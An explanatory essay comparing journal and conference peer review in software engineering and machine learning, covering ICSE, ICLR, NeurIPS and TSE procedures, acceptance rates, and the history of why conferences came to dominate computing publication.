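# Conference and journal peer review in software engineering and machine learning, and what each means for the quality of evidence

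## How a paper is reviewed at a journal, a software-engineering conference and a machine-learning conference

In peer review, researchers assess a paper written by others in their field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. The authors submit a manuscript, a few experts write reports on its merits and faults, and an editor or committee uses those reports to decide whether to publish it. The experts, called reviewers or referees, are mostly unpaid volunteers who also write papers.

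In most sciences, peer review happens at journals, but many of the most prestigious venues in computing are conferences. These are regular meetings whose organisers have full papers reviewed, publish the accepted ones in a citable collection called the proceedings, and expect authors to present them in person. Software engineering, the study of how people build and maintain software, has the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) as its leading conference, alongside the conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE) and smaller conferences for empirical work such as ESEM and EASE. Its researchers also take journals seriously, including IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering (TSE), ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology (TOSEM) and Empirical Software Engineering (EMSE). Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, centres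 on three very large conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its journals, chiefly the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) and Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), play a smaller part.

### What review is for

ICLR's program chairs, the researchers in charge of its review, gave four reasons for reviewing papers when they explained the submission rules for the 2027 conference. The main reason is to pick out the work that deserves wide attention, because the field produces far more than anyone can read. Review should also improve papers, since authors prepare more carefully when they expect criticism and reviewers point out what is still wrong. Third, people outside the field, who cannot judge the technical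 merits, take acceptance as a sign of credibility when they make policy, business or personal decisions. Finally, universities, funders and employers use publication as an early indication of quality when they allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, years before a paper's real influence becomes visible.

Most of these purposes amount to certification, a judgement by experts that a paper's claims are sound and worth attention. Publishing also provides dissemination, by bringing a finding to people who might use it. Journals and conferences provide both. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, usually on the arXiv server, so it provides only dissemination.

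The ICLR chairs also point out that reviewers judge two separate things, correctness and significance. A paper is correct if its main claims come with convincing evidence, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's shared taste in problems.

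Suppose a university team has tested an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads a software project, edits the code and runs the tests without a person directing each step. The team gave the agent 500 bug reports from open-source projects, and it fixed 40 percent of the bugs, compared with 30 percent for the best earlier agent. Questions of correctness would include whether the language model had already seen the fixes in its training data, whether passing the tests means that a bug is gone, and whether both agents had the same computing power. A question of significance would be whether a gain of ten percentage points matters when a new model might erase it within months. A reviewer who was satisfied that the results were correct could still recommend rejection because the gain seemed unimportant.

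Software-engineering reviewers say they often argue against papers for reasons other than weak methods. For *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) asked 120 reviewers for their most frequent reasons to argue against a paper, and let them name several. Insufficient methodological rigour was the most common, with 101 mentions, but 76 reviewers named an unclear contribution or motivation, and 67 named a lack of novelty or a poor account of related work. The respondents were volunteers, mostly senior academics in Europe and North America, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Still, a rejection from a software-engineering venue does not necessarily mean that the reviewers found the paper wrong.

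### At a journal

The team can submit to only one venue at a time, because most venues, including ICSE and ICLR, forbid authors to have the same paper under review elsewhere. If it chooses TSE, the manuscript can be as long as its contents justify, although the publisher charges for a regular paper that runs beyond 12 pages in final layout. Supplementary files have no limit. Members of TSE's editorial board first decide whether the paper merits a full review. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Submitting a Paper to IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, they look for a substantial new contribution, convincing evidence and a clear, accurate presentation, and they turn away a paper with a significant weakness in any of these. Rejection without full review is called a desk rejection. Since 2025, TOSEM has gone further by having three editors of different rank screen each paper before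 any reviewer sees it.

A paper that survives goes to an editor who knows the area and has to find at least three reviewers. The journal has no standing panel, so the editor invites experts individually. *SE Journals in 2036* (Menzies, Avgeriou and colleagues, 2026), written by editors of six software-engineering journals, mentions up to 20 invitations for a single TOSEM paper. The Journal of Systems and Software set a limit of 20 in 2025, and its editors desk-reject a paper that reaches it, on the assumption that the topic does not fit the journal. In the survey by Bogner and Verdecchia, 73 of the 120 reviewers had declined between three and ten journal requests in the past year, whereas the typical reviewer had declined only one or two conference invitations. The two researchers suspect that visibility partly explains the difference, since membership of a conference committee looks good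 on a CV and journal reviewing leaves hardly any public trace.

Once the reviews are in, the editor makes a recommendation and the editor-in-chief decides. The editor-in-chief can accept or reject the paper outright, but much of a journal's work is handling revisions. A minor revision involves small repairs. In a major revision, the authors can change the paper substantially, and it returns to the same reviewers where possible. If a reviewer suspects that the coding agent's model saw the bug fixes in training, the authors can rerun the experiment on bug reports filed after training ended, and the reviewer can check the new results before the paper is accepted. IEEE Computer Society's *Peer Review Schedules* typically allow 4 to 12 weeks for a major revision, so a paper that needs one takes roughly four to seven months in total if everyone is prompt.

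More rounds of review may follow. ACM, which publishes TOSEM, lets its refereed venues limit the number of major revisions but requires them to offer at least one. TSE's editors can also reject a paper and invite the authors to "revise and resubmit as new". The next version then counts as a new submission, though the authors may ask for some of the same reviewers.

Journals also handle registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan of a study before the researchers carry it out, so that the decision cannot depend on the results. The imagined team cannot use this format because it already has its results. In a journal-first arrangement, a journal accepts a paper and its authors then present it at a conference. TSE has such an arrangement with ICSE for papers that report completely new research or significantly extend earlier work. In machine learning, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled 88 journal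 papers for its December meeting, 64 of them from TMLR.

### At ICSE

A paper submitted to ICSE has to meet a deadline and fit into ten pages, including appendices, with two more for references. Review is double-anonymous, so authors remove their names from the paper and do not learn who reviewed it. A preprint can reveal who wrote the paper. ICSE's *Call for Papers* for 2027 permits preprints but recommends that authors wait for a decision before posting one.

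The reviewers come from the program committee, researchers whom the organisers appoint in advance to review and decide on submissions. The team files its paper under one of nine research areas, in this case "AI for Software Engineering". An area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers, keeps the standard consistent across that area. Committee members judge novelty, rigour, relevance, presentation, and what the conference calls verifiability and transparency. The last covers the paper's artifact, meaning the code, data and instructions behind its results. One reviewer checks any artifact that the authors attach or link to. Authors don't have to share an artifact, but they must explain why if they don't.

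A good artifact lets other researchers attempt a reproduction, which reruns a study's own data or code. A replication takes more work because it tests the claim with new data. In the imagined case, somebody would have to collect a new set of bugs and see whether the agent still does better. A reviewer's check of the artifact is normally much less thorough than either.

The authors have three days to answer the reviews in a short rebuttal, or author response, which is better for clearing up misunderstandings than for supplying missing experiments. The committee then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a major revision. For a major revision, the authors get about four weeks and one extra page. They submit the new version with the changes marked, plus a document that answers each reviewer comment. The same reviewers compare the new version with the original and with what they asked for.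 If they are not satisfied, they reject the paper, and there is no further round. The final decision comes a little under six months after the deadline, or less than four months for a paper that needs no revision.

This is the procedure a journal uses, except that it has a fixed end. ICSE's organisers liken the authors' response document to the one that accompanies a journal revision. FSE also schedules an author response and a major revision for its 2027 conference.

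### At ICLR and NeurIPS

Suppose instead that the team sees its agent mainly as an advance in machine learning and submits the paper to ICLR. The main text can be up to nine pages. References and appendices are unlimited, but reviewers do not have to read the appendices, so if the team explains there how it picked its 500 bugs, nobody might check the explanation.

ICLR uses reciprocal reviewing, which means that those who submit papers must supply reviewers. At least one author of each paper must review three or more submissions, unless nobody on the team has yet published at a recognised venue. Anyone whose name is on three or more papers must review at least six. The thousands of reviewers are therefore largely people with competing submissions. They state their preferences by "bidding" on abstracts before the organisers assign papers.

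ICLR asks each reviewer to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. A paper does not have to beat the previous best result. ICLR then publishes the reviews on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read them, without the reviewers' names. For about two weeks, the authors can reply and upload new versions of the paper, which can now be up to ten pages long. During that time, any member of the public who is logged in can also comment under their own name. Reviewers and area chairs may ignore changes that depart too far from the original paper.

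The reviewers and area chair then continue the discussion in private, and the area chair recommends a decision. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, a senior area chair compares decisions across several area chairs and takes the hardest cases to the program chairs. The authors learn whether the paper is accepted about three months after the deadline. There is no option for major revision, so if the reviewer who worried about training data is still unconvinced when the discussion closes, the team has to submit the paper elsewhere, to new reviewers. The rejected paper and its reviews stay online, now with the authors' names on the paper.

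NeurIPS uses the same website and the same ranks of reviewer, area chair and senior area chair, but authors have less room to repair a paper. Under the rules of NeurIPS (2026), they cannot upload a revised version before the decision. They may reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results, but the decision is still based on the original submission. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper, and a further discussion takes place without the authors. In 2026 the organisers also had area chairs write a first assessment before the authors replied. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) presents this as a way to tell authors which objections could lead to rejection and which they can ignore. ICML holds an exchange of three rounds, each limited to 5,000 characters.

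On the NeurIPS review form, reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and state their confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but has not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Only a 5 includes a statement that the reviewer has checked them carefully. A paper can therefore be accepted with favourable scores from reviewers who said they had not carefully checked the details. Readers can find this out because NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers.

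| | Journal (TSE) | ICSE | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit | None at submission; charges beyond 12 final pages | 10, plus 2 for references | 9, then 10 during discussion; references and appendices extra | 9, then 10 if accepted; references and appendices extra |
| Anonymity | Reviewers anonymous; practice on authors' names varies among journals | Authors and reviewers | Authors until the decision; reviewers throughout | Authors during review; reviewers throughout |
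| Reviews public? | No | No | Yes, for accepted and rejected papers | For accepted papers; for rejected ones if the authors agree |
| Scope for revision | Minor and major revisions, sometimes several rounds | One major revision, about four weeks, same reviewers | Authors may edit during the public discussion | Written replies only before the decision |
| Who reviews | At least three experts, whom an editor recruits for each paper | Appointed program committee, with an area chair | Large pool, including authors under reciprocal reviewing; area chairs | Large pool that includes many authors; area chairs |

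### The difference in scale

ICSE ran two submission cycles for its 2026 conference. In the first, the committee received 660 papers and accepted 60 directly and 101 after a major revision. In the second, it received 809 and accepted 72 directly and 88 after a major revision. Across both cycles, it accepted 321 of 1,469 submissions. Reviewers had sent back 189 of those 321 papers, or 59%, for major revision and examined them again before acceptance.

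ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, about thirteen times as many. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, roughly four for each submission. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, more than the little over 4,300 that IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering reports having published since 1975. An editor could hardly approach experts one at a time for each of 19,525 manuscripts, and a second round of review for even a third of them would add thousands of papers to the reviewers' load.

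ICLR's 2026 round was also disrupted when a malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview midway through the discussion period and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The program chairs restored every score to its value before the rebuttals, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. The program chairs later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is some reassurance about the decisions overall, but less about individual papers whose rebuttals had just changed a reviewer's mind.

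ICLR's announced acceptance rate for that year, 27.4 percent, is the share of all valid submissions (5,355 of 19,525), although the chairs gave it in a sentence about the papers that received a decision. Only 13,763 papers received one, and the conference accepted 38.9 percent of those. Most of the rest were withdrawn (5,042), and 779 were desk-rejected. (The published categories add up to 59 more than the total.) The withdrawn papers are unlikely to be a random sample. Authors see their reviews weeks before the decision and cannot submit the paper elsewhere until they withdraw it, so those with poor scores have a good reason to withdraw. The remaining papers are therefore probably stronger than the original pool, and the committee can accept a larger share of them without lowering its standard.

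ICLR's lower acceptance rate, 27.4 percent, counts every submission, so it better reflects an author's odds at the time of submission. It is also the right rate to compare with ICSE's 21.9 percent, which counts every submission too. Comparing ICSE's rate with ICLR's 38.9 percent, which excludes some submissions, would make ICLR look almost twice as lenient. Even the comparable rates are poor evidence of the quality of accepted papers, because a committee that receives mostly weak papers can reject four out of five and still accept some weak ones.

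## How conferences came to dominate publication in computing

An acceptance rate near 22 percent would be unusual in most other sciences, whose conferences accept nearly everything submitted. Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher who edited a leading journal on human-computer interaction from 1997 to 2003, gives neuroscience as an example in *Conferences, Community, and Technology* (2010). The field's annual meeting has 15,000 presentations and 30,000 participants. Neuroscientists go there to find out what is happening in the field and look to journals for quality.

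Many computing conferences once worked in a similar way. Historians and participants disagree about what changed them. Computer scientists' usual explanation, that their field moves too fast for journals, explains little by itself.

### Early proceedings and slow journals

Some computing conferences kept a lasting record almost from the beginning. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) traces this history through archives and interviews with eight American professors who earned their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. In 1951, two societies of electrical and radio engineers held a joint computer conference. They typeset the proceedings, included photographs, and wrote in the introduction that a published account of the new machines would have permanent value. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, began publishing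 the papers from its own annual meeting in 1952. By 1964, its referees were judging full papers instead of abstracts.

Many early conference authors worked in industry. At one of the large joint conferences of the early 1960s, almost all the authors came from companies such as IBM or from the RAND Corporation. Authors in industry did not need journal articles to win tenure, and Bouma-Sims suspects that they made it normal to publish finished work only in conference proceedings. The proceedings were uneven, however. Few papers from ACM's 1966 meeting attracted many citations, and many smaller meetings published no proceedings.

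University researchers had journals, but ACM's were very slow. Peter Denning, the society's president from 1980 to 1982, described the problem in *Roots of Publication Delay* (2010), a letter to the magazine Communications of the ACM. In the late 1960s, Communications and the Journal of the ACM took 12 to 18 months to decide on a paper and at least as long again to print it. Authors caused some of the delay by taking a long time over revisions. ACM was almost broke and could not afford more pages, so researchers turned to its special interest groups, which are self-governing sections for subfields such as programming languages or computer graphics. The groups' conferences got papers into print much sooner.

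ACM could have relieved the pressure by starting more journals. It asked for comments on the problem in 1969, but the first of its specialised Transactions journals did not appear until 1975. One difficulty was that ACM sent every journal to every member, so each new title would go to thousands of people with no interest in its subject. A special interest group, by contrast, could form one year and hold a conference the next, and by June 1979 there were 31 active groups.

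Some authors were already choosing conferences over journals by then. According to the proposal for ACM's database journal, many of 52 papers that had appeared at three meetings in 1974 would have gone to Communications of the ACM if their authors had not had so many other outlets. The proposer had an interest in showing there was enough material for a new journal, and Bouma-Sims allows for some exaggeration.

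### Grudin's account: how archiving changed the conference

Grudin dates the decisive change to the 1980s and starts his explanation with the word processor. Before then, to hand out proceedings, a conference had to pay for editing and typesetting or paste figures and tables onto typewritten pages. By the early 1980s, most computer scientists had text editors or word processors and decent printers, so authors could prepare their own pages to a common format. From 1985 on, hardly any major computing conference waited until after the event to produce its proceedings, which were printed as cheap paperbacks.

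The second step was ACM's decision to print many more copies of the proceedings than attendees would need and try to sell the surplus to libraries, since an extra copy cost very little. Libraries were slow to buy, so for years after a conference anyone could order a copy by post at roughly the cost of printing. Some special interest groups also sent the proceedings to thousands of members. Scientists had invented journals because meetings neither circulated results widely nor preserved them. ACM's conference proceedings did both more than a decade before the society opened its online Digital Library in 1997.

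Conferences then became more selective, for several reasons. ACM wanted papers good enough to sell to libraries, which also preferred thin volumes. Authors took more care over a paper once they knew it would last. Researchers who liked small conferences, where everybody attends the same talks, preferred rejecting more papers to running parallel sessions. Grudin reports that the 1982 meeting that led to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, accepted 45 percent of submissions. CHI's median acceptance rate was 27 percent over its first 13 years and 22 percent over the next 13.

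Finally, the societies made it harder to turn a conference paper into a journal article. Until the late 1980s, ACM and IEEE, the engineers' society that publishes TSE, let authors republish a conference paper in a journal word for word. Grudin's *Journal-Conference Interaction and the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (2013) explains that both abandoned the policy because, once libraries and readers could get either version, printing the same paper twice looked like self-plagiarism and a needless expense. Editors and reviewers then demanded more and more new material. Some rejected articles that merged two conference papers unless they also contained new data. An author whose conference paper was already permanent, easy to find and increasingly respected had little reason to do the extra work.

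This last step matters because cheap proceedings can explain why conference papers gained readers, but not why authors stopped writing the journal version afterwards. A 2018 bibliometric study by Jinseok Kim, which Bouma-Sims cites, is consistent with this account. Kim concluded that conference articles in computer science seem to be a separate channel of communication and not merely a stage on the way to a journal.

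Grudin also gives a reason why the change was mainly North American. Professional organisations in Europe and Asia did not sell cheap proceedings after the event, so authors there still needed journals for people to be able to find their work. Universities there continued to judge them by their journal articles. The leading American journals on human-computer interaction, which had once published mostly American authors, filled up with articles from abroad. In 2010 Grudin observed that some European countries had only recently begun to recognise selective conference papers.

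The geographical contrast is the best evidence in Grudin's account, since computer science was just as young and changed just as quickly in Europe. The rest depends heavily on Grudin's experience of one subfield and one journal. Grudin mentions that correlational data exist but gives a logical argument instead.

### Rival explanations

Computer scientists tend to cite speed as the reason conferences dominate their field. In a survey for a 1994 report by the US National Research Council, a substantial majority of the responding academics in experimental computing preferred conferences for making an intellectual impact, primarily because they were timely. But neuroscientists and physicists also compete to publish first, and their fields kept journals as their main venue. The wish for speed can explain why an author in computing chooses a conference over a slow journal, but not why computing,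 unlike neuroscience, had prestigious conferences to choose from.

Money may partly explain why computing met impatience with slow publication by turning to conferences rather than faster journals. In 1983, when ACM was trying to revive Communications of the ACM, its representatives visited the journal Science to learn how it got reviews so quickly. Science's editors telephoned possible reviewers, asked for an answer within two weeks and sent out the manuscripts by courier. Denning recalled that ACM's executive committee decided this was far too expensive.

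Explanations based on the field's youth and rapid growth face a similar objection. Bouma-Sims argues that genetics was also young and fast-moving, yet geneticists did not switch to conferences to publish their growing output. Still, youth probably helped conferences in the 1950s, because a new discipline has fewer established journals to displace. Journals may also have been unable to keep up with the sharp rise in papers in the 1980s.

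The evidence on cheap proceedings is more mixed, and it casts some doubt on Grudin's chronology. IEEE's Computer Society was already actively selling old proceedings in the early 1970s. A 1973 issue of its magazine listed two pages of volumes for sale, going back to 1967, and one staff member regularly took a stock of them to conferences. None of the eight professors Bouma-Sims interviewed mentioned word processors or printing. Most remembered conferences as important from the start of their careers, but one, who worked in artificial intelligence, recalled that a journal paper was at first worth perhaps two conference papers and that conferences gained standing during the 1980s.

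The word processor therefore cannot have started the process, although it may well have sped it up. The other half of Grudin's explanation, that the societies turned conference papers into a permanent, widely available record, holds up better, though this happened a decade earlier than Grudin suggests and IEEE's Computer Society did it before ACM. A former publications employee of the Computer Society recalled that the wider IEEE pushed its proceedings less aggressively, and electrical engineers, who make up much of its membership, continued to rely on journals. This comparison is rough and rests on one person's memory, but it fits Grudin's account.

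Tenure rules came too late to be the original cause of conferences' dominance. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, an organisation of North American computing departments and laboratories, published a memo to help universities judge computer scientists for promotion. The memo, written by three prominent professors, described conference publication as "both rigorous and prestigious". By then, according to Grudin, top universities were already hiring graduate students with no journal articles as faculty. Earlier pressure from promotion committees had, if anything, worked against conferences. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote in *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research* (2009) that this pressure was partly responsible for the community's ambivalence about conferences during the 1980s and 1990s.

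Bouma-Sims attributes the dominance of conferences to path dependence, an economist's term for outcomes that depend on earlier choices as well as on present conditions. A doctoral student in 1980 might have heard from a supervisor that the best work went to certain conferences. By sending good work there, the student helped make the advice true for the next generation. Four of the eight professors said that ideally conferences would carry preliminary results and journals the final version, but those who saw problems seemed resigned to the system. Grudin describes a panel at a 2012 Computing Research Association meeting where the audience voted that publishing needed to change, then voted that it was not the time to organise an effort to change it.

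Path dependence explains well why conferences kept their position, but something else must have given them an early advantage. Early archived proceedings, authors from industry and ACM's slow journals may together have done so. The end of free republication then removed the usual next step after a conference paper, which was to publish it in a journal. This seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence is almost entirely American and much of it comes from people's memories.

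### Where software engineering and machine learning part

Software engineering's leading journal and leading conference both date from 1975, when IEEE's Computer Society launched TSE and, together with ACM's special interest group on software engineering, began ICSE. Researchers in the new field therefore did not have to use a conference as a substitute for a missing journal. The society's journals also do not seem to have had ACM's difficulties. A staff member who joined in 1973 remembered the backlog as "healthy", and Bouma-Sims found fewer complaints about delays there than at ACM. Researchers later founded more journals, including TOSEM and EMSE, and more conferences, including the International Conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), which now ranks with ICSE and FSE among the field's main conferences.

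| Year | Software engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | ICSE (conference) and TSE (journal) | |
| 1980 | | First machine-learning workshop, the forerunner of ICML |
| 1986 | | Machine Learning (journal) |
| 1987 | | NeurIPS (conference), then called NIPS |
| 1992 | TOSEM (journal) | |
| 1993 | FSE (conference) | ICML changes from a workshop to a conference |
| 1996 | EMSE (journal) | |
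| 1997 | ASE (conference) takes its present name | |
| 2000 | | JMLR (journal) |
| 2013 | | ICLR (conference) |
| 2022 | | TMLR (journal) |

Machine learning also had an early journal, so having one cannot be the whole reason. When the journal *Machine Learning* appeared in 1986, ICML was still an occasional workshop. The International Machine Learning Society's *Previous ICML Conferences* starts with a 1980 meeting in Pittsburgh and uses the word "conference" only from 1993. As late as 2006, ICML drew only about 500 people, according to George Mason University's *R.S. Michalski gives a banquet address* (2006).

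Software engineering may also have kept its journals because many of its researchers are European. Grudin reports that European universities went on rewarding journal articles for longer, which would have given the field more people to write and review them. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the rest of Grudin's account. More recently, journal-first arrangements have let software engineers publish in a journal and still reach a conference audience.

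#### The break with Machine Learning

A well-known dispute over publishing in machine learning was about who should control a journal. On 8 October 2001, Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, circulated a letter in which forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* announced their resignation. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (2001) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became two of the best-known figures in deep learning.

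Their complaint was about access. Kluwer, the commercial publisher, charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120, and paid none of that income to authors. The forty wrote that this arrangement had made sense fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily and a new journal needed a publisher to reach its readers. Now that papers could reach readers over the internet, they saw little benefit in a system that secured a company's income by limiting who could read their work.

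They could also move to JMLR, which Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded in the spring of 2000. Its editorial board controlled the website, anybody could read the articles for free, and authors kept their copyright, while MIT Press sold a printed edition. Publishing in a new journal is a risk for young researchers, because a tenure committee may not have heard of it. In *The future's bright, the future's online*, a news report on the resignations, Gavaghan thought the forty names would strongly signal to such committees that JMLR should count.

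Not all of the editorial board resigned, contrary to Gavaghan's report. Robert Holte, the executive editor, stayed on with some of the others and replied within the week. In *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (2001), Holte pointed out that authors could already post their papers on their own websites and that Kluwer kept each accepted article free online until it appeared in print. He thought there was enough good research for two journals. Kluwer (2001) added that Machine Learning rejected over 55 percent of submissions and still published more than 1,300 pages a year.

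The people who resigned wanted JMLR, itself a journal, to have rigorous peer review and become the field's flagship, so the episode does not explain why conferences won. It does show how much machine-learning researchers valued free and immediate circulation. Once they could circulate papers this way without a journal, journals had only certification left to offer, and conferences were competing to provide that too.

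#### arXiv and the founding of ICLR

Authors could soon easily circulate their own papers by posting preprints on arXiv. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, relied on it especially heavily. KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) reports that some of their preprints started entire subfields before the papers had appeared in any journal or conference.

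Bengio and Yann LeCun built a conference, ICLR, around this habit. They were general chairs of the first meeting, held in Scottsdale, Arizona, from 2 to 4 May 2013. In *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, they explained that researchers studying how machines learn useful representations of data had no common venue, even though the subject mattered to vision, speech and language research. Authors had to post a paper on arXiv before submitting it, and ICLR still asked for an arXiv number in its 2015 round. The other half of the founders' plan was public reviewing, which is part of a larger argument about whether papers should be reviewed before they are published.

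ICLR's organisers still left a place for a journal, promising in their first call for papers that selected papers could be extended for a special issue of JMLR. A good paper would start as a preprint, go on to a conference and end in a journal, much as papers had before ACM and IEEE changed their rules on republication. Today's journal-first papers at NeurIPS go from journal to conference instead.

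### How much computing publishes at conferences

In October 2020, Bouma-Sims found that 51.5 percent of the records in dblp, a bibliographic database of computer science, were conference papers (2,520,597 of 4,893,920). The rest included books, theses and preprints as well as journal articles. The yearly number of conference papers nearly reached that of journal papers in 1986 and passed it in 1988.

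Two flaws in the database bias these figures in opposite directions. It inflates the conference share by grouping workshop papers with conference papers, although workshops generally carry much less prestige. It also understates that share by omitting many early conferences. For example, ACM's symposium on computer-science education is missing until its 17th meeting. The crossover could therefore have come before 1988, or a little later if workshops do not count.

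Conference proceedings are more prominent in computer science than in the neighbouring field of electrical engineering, according to the SCImago Journal Rank, a citation-based ranking that gives more weight to citations from prestigious publications. In 2019, the top-ranked publication in computer science was the proceedings of a computer-vision conference. Only four of the top 50 publications in electrical engineering were conference proceedings, and two of those were also listed under computer science.

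Neither the dblp count nor the SCImago ranking separates software engineering from machine learning, and the sizes of their venues are only a crude substitute. TSE has averaged about 85 papers a year since 1975, though its recent volumes are probably larger than the early ones. For 2026, ICSE accepted nearly four times that average and ICLR more than 60 times. These figures suggest that a leading software-engineering journal can still publish a noticeable part of its field's work, whereas a machine-learning journal would have to be enormous to do the same. Calculating either field's conference share would require a count of all its journals and smaller meetings.

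## The case for conferences as the main channel

Many computer scientists would keep conferences as the main place to publish. In the Computing Research Association's influential 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman argued that prestigious conferences were inferior to prestigious journals only in their page limits and the little time they left for polishing. "In those dimensions that count most, conferences are superior," they wrote. They meant speed (seven months to print, against one to two years for journals), the chance to present work to peers, and the number of reviews (four or five per paper, against two or three).

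Within software engineering, *Choosing a venue* (Ernst, 2006) similarly advises young researchers to prefer conferences because they have higher status, reach more people, decide faster, reject more papers and demand more novelty. Journals, by comparison, often accept an article when only 20 to 30 percent of it goes beyond an earlier conference paper.

Status is a good reason for an individual author to choose a conference, but it doesn't justify the system. Ernst calls conferences' status partly a historical accident that sustains itself, and the same reasoning would favor journals in neuroscience, where they have the higher status. The argument from selectivity has also weakened. Ernst put acceptance rates at good conferences at around 10 percent, whereas ICSE accepted 21.9 percent of submissions for 2026. In the association's newer memo, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing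 Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still rank conferences "on par with or preferred to journals". They cite acceptance rates below 20 percent as an example of how competitive conferences are, but neither ICSE nor ICLR now has a rate that low.

*Computer Science should stay young* (Barak, 2016) goes further than either by explaining why the conference format itself should work better. Barak, a theorist, had edited for the Journal of the ACM and chaired the program committee of FOCS, a leading theory conference. He accepts many criticisms of conferences but argues that they apply equally to any form of peer review.

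### Fixed dates and reviewers' time

Authors who met ICSE's deadline of 30 June 2026 knew they would have a first decision on 20 October. A journal recruits reviewers separately for each paper, so it can only estimate when a decision will come. A known date matters to a doctoral student about to apply for jobs, or to a team whose coding agent may soon be out of date.

Conferences guarantee a decision by a fixed date, but not publication. ICSE rejects nearly four in five papers, and their authors have to start again elsewhere, so the time a conference saves depends heavily on how often a paper is rejected. Fixed dates can also add waiting time. When ICSE had two deadlines a year, authors who submitted in March presented their work 13 months later, which van Deursen and Storey (2025), in *ICSE Research Track will Move to Single Cycle*, describe as "long in a rapidly evolving field". The steering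 committee has since dropped the spring deadline. Large conferences can also commit to decision dates in advance, as ICLR does for its thousands of papers.

Barak argues that deadlines make reviewers easier to recruit, because a conference chair can sign up a committee before the papers arrive, while a journal editor has to chase potential reviewers for every submission. He estimated that the papers FOCS handled in six months would have taken decades at the pace of the Journal of the ACM.

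Barak answers the complaint that conference reviews are rushed by arguing that the time available per paper does not depend on who organises the reviewing. If researchers write X papers a year and are willing to spend Y hours reviewing them, the average paper gets Y/X hours. Moving everything to journals would not create more hours, and it might even reduce them, since the software-engineering reviewers whom Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed turned down far more requests from journals than from conferences.

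The weak point in this argument is that reviewers spend time on every submission, and one paper can be submitted many times. If every conference assigns four reviewers to a paper and accepts a quarter of submissions, and authors resubmit with the same odds until they succeed, the average paper takes four submissions and 16 reviews, mostly from people who have never seen it before. Allowing revisions would save some of that effort, because the same reviewers could check whether the authors had fixed a known problem.

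ICLR gets more reviewers by requiring authors to review, though this does not ensure that the reviewers know the subject. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both conference organisers and journal editors have struggled to find enough reviewers with the right expertise.

### Judging papers side by side

Barak argues that people find it much easier to judge papers in a batch than one at a time. This applies especially to junior reviewers, who have read too few papers to have formed a standard of their own. A journal editor who receives the imagined paper on a coding agent must decide largely in isolation whether a gain of ten percentage points deserves publication. A committee member with 20 papers to read may have several others about coding agents, and can then see whether such a gain is unusual that year.

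When a program committee meets, its members can compare their standards as well as the papers, whereas journal reviewers may never read one another's reports. Lieven Eeckhout chaired the program committee of the 2020 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), whose 62 members considered 428 submissions. Three members and at least two other reviewers read each paper, and the committee then met for a day and a half. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Eeckhout called the meeting invaluable for "setting the bar" and for spelling out disagreements before a decision. McKinley (2015), in *More on Improving Reviewing Quality with Double-Blind Reviewing*, adds that reviewers are more accountable when they must defend their opinions before a whole committee.

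These are the impressions of experienced chairs. McKinley strongly favours meeting in person but knew of no research on whether it leads to better publications than online discussion or an editor's decision.

Comparing papers also helps reviewers judge significance more than it helps them judge correctness. Reading five other papers on coding agents will show a reviewer whether this team's gain is large, but not whether its model had already seen the bug fixes in training. The National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), the source of the 1999 memo's figures, similarly reported that conference reviewers focused much more on whether work was important and timely, while journal reviewers tended to ask whether the results were right and the weaknesses fixable.

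Software engineering has already moved away from in-person committee meetings. *My Last Program Committee Meeting?* (van Deursen, 2018) reported that ICSE would hold its committee meetings online from 2019. *Opening ICSE 2021* (van Deursen and Xie, 2021) reported that the committee had 159 members by 2021, and that they discussed the reviewing procedure in six sessions across three time bands.

ICSE now leaves consistency to its area chairs. If the 1,469 submissions for 2026 had been divided evenly among nine areas, each would have had about 163, fewer than the 209 papers that one ISCA committee handled in the early 1990s. The areas vary in size, and "AI for Software Engineering" is probably much larger than average, but a group of specialists could still compare most of the papers in one area.

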